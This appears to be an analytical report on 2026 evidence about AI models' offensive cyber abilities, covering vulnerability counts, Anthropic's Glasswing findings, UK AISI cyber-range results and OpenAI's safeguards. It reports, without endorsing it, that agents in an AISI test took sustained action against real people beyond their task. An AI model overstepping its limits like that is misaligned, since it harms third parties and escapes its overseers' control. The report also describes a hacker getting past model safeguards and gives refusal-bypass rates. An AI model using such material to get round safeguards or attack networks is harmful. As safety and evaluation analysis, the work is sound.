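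Every attempt to repeat a known discovery benefits from hindsight, because the researchers know which files are worth examining. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) avoided this by also looking for new flaws, and found some using a specialised workflow with older Claude models and GLM 5.1, an open-weight model. This is the best evidence that finding zero-days didn't depend on Mythos Preview. An expert had to design the workflow, but the underlying framework is open-source, so less skilled people may be able to reuse it.

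In Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, an open model that cost $4.29 a run beat Mythos at finding web flaws that let one user open another's records. The comparison is rough, because Semgrep scored Mythos by a different method and had it look for many other kinds of flaw at the same time.

None of this disproves the jump in exploit building. Fort's models described how an attack might work, but nobody asked them to build and run one. The sceptics were right that Anthropic was not the only one able to find flaws, but many of them then dismissed the claim about exploit building, which had the strongest evidence.

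### Saxe's argument

Even if Mythos Preview is as good as Anthropic says, attacks may not rise much. Joshua Saxe argues in *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks* that commentators assumed a large rise without thinking about what attackers want.

1. Attackers use the easiest means that will get them what they want.
2. Most of them can already get it through phishing, reused passwords and known vulnerabilities.
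3. A shortage of new flaws is therefore not what holds most of them back.
4. So a model that ends the shortage will not cause a sudden explosion of attacks.

Saxe supports this with earlier predictions that convincing chatbots, cloned voices and deepfakes would bring a flood of fraud and misinformation. These tools are now almost free and need no skill, yet in Saxe's view attackers have adopted them only gradually. Using a new exploit against a real target takes more skill and preparation, so adoption should be slower still.

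The first premise is reasonable. The affiliate, for example, has no reason to swap rented ransomware for an unreliable agent. The second premise fits the baseline well, since simple methods worked against TalkTalk, Uber and the owners of the 600 firewalls. But it only covers most attackers, and a few spies or well-organised gangs who are short of zero-days could do a lot of damage with more of them.

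The third premise holds for new flaws but not for exploits in general. Saxe's own list of simple means includes known vulnerabilities, and some of these have no published exploit. A model that can build one from the patch removes a real obstacle, and Mythos Preview does this much better than its predecessors. An attacker's goals can also grow. A criminal who makes a living robbing 50 shops might be glad to rob 500 if it took almost no extra work.

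The conclusion still holds in a modest form. Saxe argued that attacks would not suddenly explode, but expects attackers' use of AI to keep rising, so a steady increase in attacks would not prove the argument wrong.

### Three replies

A reader commented on Saxe's essay that the flood had already come. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025, which the reader described as fairly consistent growth of 20–30% a year. The two totals imply about 38% a year. But consistent growth is weak evidence that AI had an effect, because the period begins almost three years before ChatGPT, and growth should have sped up afterwards if AI had caused a surge. Most of these losses also come from fraud, so they are relevant to Saxe's comparison with chatbots but hardly to software flaws.

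Better evidence comes from how quickly attackers use newly published flaws. Google's threat researchers counted 141 vulnerabilities that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. The monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. The researchers attribute the rise to attackers rapidly building exploits for selected high-risk flaws, not to a flood of new zero-days. This supports Saxe's view of zero-days but otherwise favors Saxe's critics. Google's researchers say only that attackers may be using AI to study patches, so AI's share of the rise is unknown.

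The third reply is that restricting one model achieves little if open-weight models catch up. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) cites an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese model released about two months after Anthropic's Opus 4.5. Kimi was competitive on structured security tasks but worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Uren also discusses the low-skill hacker who breached 14 companies with Claude and Codex. The two models flagged only ten usage policy violations in more than 1,000 sessions, and Uren thinks an open-weight model could now do the same work.

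That is plausible for ordinary hacking, where Uren's evidence is strongest, though nobody reran the attacks to check. "Moot" goes too far for the abilities that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview, because Kimi was behind on those. Still, no company can restrict an open-weight model after releasing it, so Uren's advice that governments put more effort into defence than into controlling models makes sense even if the gap lasts another year.

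### The vulnerability counts of 2026

More than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been published in 2026 by mid-November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by 13 November (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). By a different count, 48,150 were published in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck believes that searches with AI account for most of what the company is seeing.

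The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, which fits Saxe's argument. But the total number of flaws has doubled. On these figures, the number exploited would have doubled too, from about 670 in 2025 to about 1,400 by mid-November 2026.

VulnCheck's other findings don't fit that calculation easily. In Open Source Security's *VulnCheck State of Exploitation* (2026), a podcast about the first half of the year, VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity said that the number of exploited vulnerabilities was not growing year over year. Exploitation may have risen in the autumn, or the two figures may cover different sets of flaws. Google's 141 is also far below either total, so the companies define exploitation differently. Flaws published in October have also had little time to be exploited. The counts rule out an increase as large as the most alarming predictions implied, but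 they can't show whether exploitation rose a little or doubled.

### How many Glasswing flaws have been fixed

In November, VulnCheck also examined Anthropic's public record of its findings in open-source software, and gave its verdict in the title of *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The breakdown below comes from *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

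| Status on 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| All findings Anthropic reported | 37,966 |
| Listed individually in the public record | 7,349 |
| – Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| – Duplicates | 1,654 |
| – Withdrawn | 419 |
| – Marked fixed | 217 |
| – Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |

The 217 fixes are 0.6% of all findings but about 4% of the valid, unique ones in the public record. The second percentage is fairer, because a maintainer can't fix a flaw that nobody has reported. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that Anthropic's dashboard counts more fixes because it includes those by maintainers who never replied to the report. Its total is 629, or 12% of the 5,087 findings Anthropic had reported by then. In May the figure was 97 out of 1,596, or 6%, according to a dashboard statement quoted by Openwall (2026). Neither count includes what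 partners such as Microsoft fixed in their own products, so the project has led to more fixes than the public record shows.

Its critics have a stronger case about the work it creates. In October, Anthropic acknowledged in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that its staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. It sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for them. Of 34 newer reports on curl, Stenberg rejected 19, confirmed six as minor and left nine undecided. Anthropic's stated accuracy of 94.2% covers only findings that outside firms had reviewed, and it counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix as correct.

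The severity ratings also look less reliable than they did in April. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Anthropic's contractors may have judged flaws by what an attacker could do in theory, and maintainers by how people use the software.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, and took this as evidence against the "danger narrative". With so few cases, the true share could be as high as about 1.6%, so it may be no lower than the share for vulnerabilities in general. More importantly, Anthropic reported these flaws to the people who could fix them. If the programme worked, one would hope to see little exploitation, so the low rate doesn't show what criminals would have done if they had found the flaws first.

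The 4,866 reported but unfixed flaws are of little use to unskilled attackers while the details stay private. Each patch will make a flaw more useful to them against owners who are slow to install it. In Xiao and colleagues' Windows example, even a fairly fast automatic system took seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's machines. Mythos Preview would have finished all its Windows exploits before the first machine received the patch.

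## The UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks

Besides finding a flaw and building an exploit for it, an attacker trying to take over a company's network usually has to map the network, steal passwords, move between machines and gain more control. Most of these steps depend on earlier ones. A capture-the-flag challenge normally tests one of these skills, while a cyber range, a simulated network for practising or testing attacks, tests whether an attacker can combine them.

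The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs AI agents on its own ranges, which it describes as networks of machines, services and vulnerabilities that experts have arranged into an attack chain. The attacker starts with access to the network, so the ranges leave out the phishing and password reuse that unskilled attackers often use to get in.

### The Last Ones

AISI's simulated network The Last Ones has about 20 machines in four sections. Taking it over requires 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

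Small chances of failure compound here as they do in the nine-stage ransomware estimate, and this chain is much longer. An attacker with a 90% chance of passing each step and no retries would finish 3% of the time. At 95% per step, they would finish 19% of the time, and at 99%, 72%. Real agents can retry and some steps are harder than others, but compounding helps explain why a model can do well on single challenges and still rarely finish a range.

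In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview had solved 73% of expert-level challenges but completed The Last Ones in only 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before. Mythos Preview got through 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, got through 16. The average of 22 implies that the seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps. A real intruder who got that far might already have found something worth stealing, so the completion rate understates the danger.

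The range was easy to attack because it had no defenders or defensive tools, and an agent faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks that it already had access to. Unskilled attackers also get into weak networks, but once inside they seldom do work that would take an expert 20 hours.

The Decoder reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI tested in May, completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between their results more than a third of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, gentic.news reports 2 successes in 10 attempts, while *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports 3. With so few attempts, neither figure is enough to tell which company's model was better.

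The newer Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The April version had failed, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure was poor evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

Later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, came close to finishing The Last Ones on average, according to The Decoder. AISI had warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could no longer be used to tell the best models apart.

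### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cybersecurity agency, helped review its design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate account systems for the company's corporate, management and research parts, a special workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automatic protection software on the machines.

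Each agent started on a computer with standard hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no login. AISI told it only its goal, which was to obtain the administrator's credentials for the research part.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | – | – |
| Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 | Failed | – |
| Mythos Preview (May) | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – |
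| GPT-5.5 | 2 or 3 of 10 | Failed | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Close to finishing on average | – | Failed every time |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | 12 of 12 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). That is why AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) refers to success in "every completed run". GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, but even that would be high for a network of this kind.

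GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, refers to the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The median run took almost three times as long. Still, RAND's lowest level of attacker, with $1,000 to spend, could afford nearly six runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost.

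An unskilled attacker with ready-made tools would very probably have failed. Scanners look for known weaknesses, and AISI had not planted any route for them to find. The FortiGate attacker, who had AI help, mostly gave up when faced with patched software and closed ports.

When the obvious approaches failed, the two Astra models worked out new ones, which the FortiGate attacker could not do. According to AISI's technical report, which Zorz quotes, they "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on cryptography and on the inner workings of operating systems and network protocols. AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour on its earlier ranges. It also differs clearly from GTG-1002's campaign, in which Claude mostly ran familiar tools against familiar weaknesses.

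The comparison with human experts is much less certain. Zero Energy has no planned route, so it has no fixed list of steps like the 32 in The Last Ones. There seems to be no published estimate of how long experts would need, and no record of people attempting it. A good team might take a week or a month, or might fail.

The best substitute is GPT-5.6 Sol. It never solved Zero Energy, even though it could nearly finish a chain that would take an expert 20 hours and OpenAI had rated its hacking ability as High. This makes it hard to argue that the network was easy.

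### How the test differed from a real attack

AISI disclosed many limits on the result, some of which weaken it more than others. The table compares the test with an attack on a similar real company.

| Condition | Effect on the attacker | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards switched off | Easier | The public version refuses many requests |
| Nobody responding to alerts | Easier | Staff could have cut the attacker off |
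| Error in the range's router | Easier than AISI intended | It let the agents skip a stage |
| A Windows protection for stored credentials switched off | Easier | Stealing credentials takes less work |
| Updates from before September 2026 | Easier than on an up-to-date network | Later fixes were missing |
| One narrow goal | Probably easier | A criminal also has to profit from the access |
| Small network without cloud services | Unclear | There is less to search, but also less to exploit |
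| No employees or neglected old systems | Harder | There was nobody to deceive and little clutter to exploit |
| No human guidance | Harder | An expert could have redirected a stuck agent |

The sizes of these effects are unknown. To measure them, AISI would have to repeat the test while changing one condition at a time, which would take many more runs.

The router error is the most awkward of them for AISI. The agents were supposed to break into the company's outward-facing machines first, but the error let them make their connections appear to come from inside the network and so reach the protected services directly. The result doesn't show that the models could have passed the first stage as AISI designed it.

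But real companies make mistakes in setting up their equipment, and attackers look for them. AISI had not planned this opening, and the models found it anyway. The test was easier than attacking a perfectly configured company, but perhaps no easier than attacking an ordinary one. That depends on whether a real router would probably have the same error, since a simulated network can fail in ways that a physical one doesn't.

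Verizon's figures on patching suggest that missing updates are also common, so a network a few months behind on them is not an unusual target. It would be a poor model of a bank that installs every urgent fix within days.

These conditions matter less for comparing the models. AISI switched off the safeguards for all three, and GPT-5.6 Sol presumably faced the same router error and missing updates. If so, these conditions can't explain why it failed and the other two succeeded. The evidence for a large improvement between the models is therefore much stronger than the evidence about how either Astra model would do against a real company.

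Attempts are also cheap enough that an attacker can afford many failures. If each attempt still cost $168 but only one in ten succeeded under real conditions, a successful break-in would cost $1,680 on average. That is too much for RAND's lowest level of attacker but well within the budget of the next. The estimate applies best to someone who attacks many companies once each, because repeated attempts on the same company may alert its staff, who can then close the route the agent was using.

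AISI also noted that better supporting software or a bigger computing budget could improve the results. Since GPT-6.2 Astra already succeeded every time, it could improve only by finishing faster or more cheaply, or by doing better on a harder network.

Restricted internet access may also have handicapped the agents. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute used to give agents internet access to match what an attacker would have. During one such test, agents took sustained action against real people that was not part of their task. AISI reported this in August, paused its highest-risk hacking tests, and resumed most testing around the start of October with tighter controls. If the Zero Energy runs took place under those controls, the agents had less freedom than a criminal would give them.

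### Defenders who fight back

In April, AISI had said it would work on ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Zero Energy partly met this goal with software that automatically blocks some attacks, but it had no security team, human or AI, to investigate an alert and remove the intruder.

This is probably the most important difference from a well-run company. At the median speed, an attack by GPT-6.2 Astra that began at 6 p.m. would finish at about 9:30 a.m. A bank with staff on duty all night would have 15 hours to notice it, while a small manufacturer might have nobody looking until it was almost over.

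How much time defenders have to respond depends on how much detectable activity the agent produces. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 52% on evasion challenges, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On vulnerability research and exploitation, the average rose from 85% to 100%. So the newer model was better at breaking in but apparently no better at avoiding detection. Irregular's challenges were single exercises, and AISI's agents had no reason to avoid detection, so these scores don't show how often a security team would have caught AISI's agents.

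Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". This seems to contradict AISI, which describes Zero Energy as hardened, but the two organisations probably mean different things by the word. Zero Energy had strong controls, but it lacked a credential protection and recent updates, and had the router error. Irregular's targets may have had fewer gaps. GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes are therefore poor evidence that it can break into the best-defended networks.

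Researchers outside AISI have tested AI attackers against active defenders. In one published set of 20 experiments, AI agents imitating five well-known hacking groups attacked two simulated networks while other AI agents defended them. The attackers compromised between 2 and 12 machines on the company network in each of ten runs, but were far less successful on the military network. Active defenders therefore don't always stop AI attackers. The experiments don't measure how much the defenders helped, which would require running the same attacks without them.

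### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

AISI concluded that the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models as Critical. OpenAI's definition of that level covers zero-days, but a model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

Zero Energy was close to a direct test of this second way to qualify. The models had a goal but no instructions on how to reach it, and they did original research along the way. OpenAI's wording refers to targets in the plural, while AISI tested one network, which was simulated and had an accidental opening. These limits are a reason to run more tests but a weak reason to lower the rating, because the threshold is supposed to bring in safeguards before anyone has used the ability against real victims.

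AISI's agreement has some value because OpenAI had made the original judgement about its own product. But it doesn't show that OpenAI is ahead of its rivals, because AISI had not yet run the rivals' models on Zero Energy.

### What the result means for beginners

AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, but the test's set-up provides some evidence. GTG-1002 needed skilled people to build its software and check Claude's work, whereas the Astra models received a single goal and no further help. A beginner can state a goal as easily as an expert, so the uplift could be very large on a network like this one, where a beginner without AI would almost never succeed.

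The beginner would still have to choose a company, get the agent onto its network, hide the attack's origin and turn the stolen access into money. AISI did the first two for the models and didn't test the other two. A chatbot can give advice, but the 3AM and JadePuffer cases suggest that criminals still arrange much of this themselves.

A beginner can get GPT-6 Astra for the price of a subscription. When OpenAI launched the model, it said that all customers on its Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans would have access within days, as would programmers through its own and other companies' services. Anthropic, by contrast, restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations. Because GPT-6 Astra is so easy to get, preventing its misuse depends almost entirely on the safeguards that AISI had switched off.

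OpenAI reports that when it tested attempts to get round the hacking safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The share that got through fell by almost four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk, and has improved its monitoring of activity spread over several conversations.

These percentages are hard to convert into a number of attacks. People can try more than once, so the share who eventually get an answer may be higher than 8.5%. But a 15-hour attack needs the model's cooperation throughout, and a refusal or a suspended account at any point could end it. Safeguards could stop most complete attacks even if they miss some requests. OpenAI chose the test requests itself, and real criminals may behave differently. Claude and Codex rarely flagged the hacker who used them to breach 14 companies, though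 those were older models.

Thesis9 is therefore right that the result doesn't show that any user of the public version could get into a real company. The main reasons are now the safeguards and the lack of testing against defenders, rather than the user's lack of skill.

Safeguards would largely stop mattering if attackers used open-weight models. On The Last Ones, these models were about seven months behind the best closed ones, according to The Decoder. AISI's overall comparison found a shorter gap of four months. If the seven-month gap also applied to Zero Energy, an open-weight model might solve it by about July 2027, counting from AISI's report. This is a rough guess, because AISI measured the gap on a much easier network.

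Attempts are also cheap. A full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At the lowest price, an attacker could make more than 800 attempts for $1,000, though all of them might fail.

Criminals were already using such models in the autumn of 2026, though for simpler work. A week before AISI published its result, the NCSC described a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses.

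NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published the same day as AISI's report, used stronger language than the agency's earlier statement. The two are consistent, because the earlier statement was about what attackers were doing and the later one was about what the newest models could do in a test. In the attacks the NCSC had seen by late November, AI was making familiar break-ins faster and cheaper, and companies that had fixed their familiar weaknesses were still much harder to get into.
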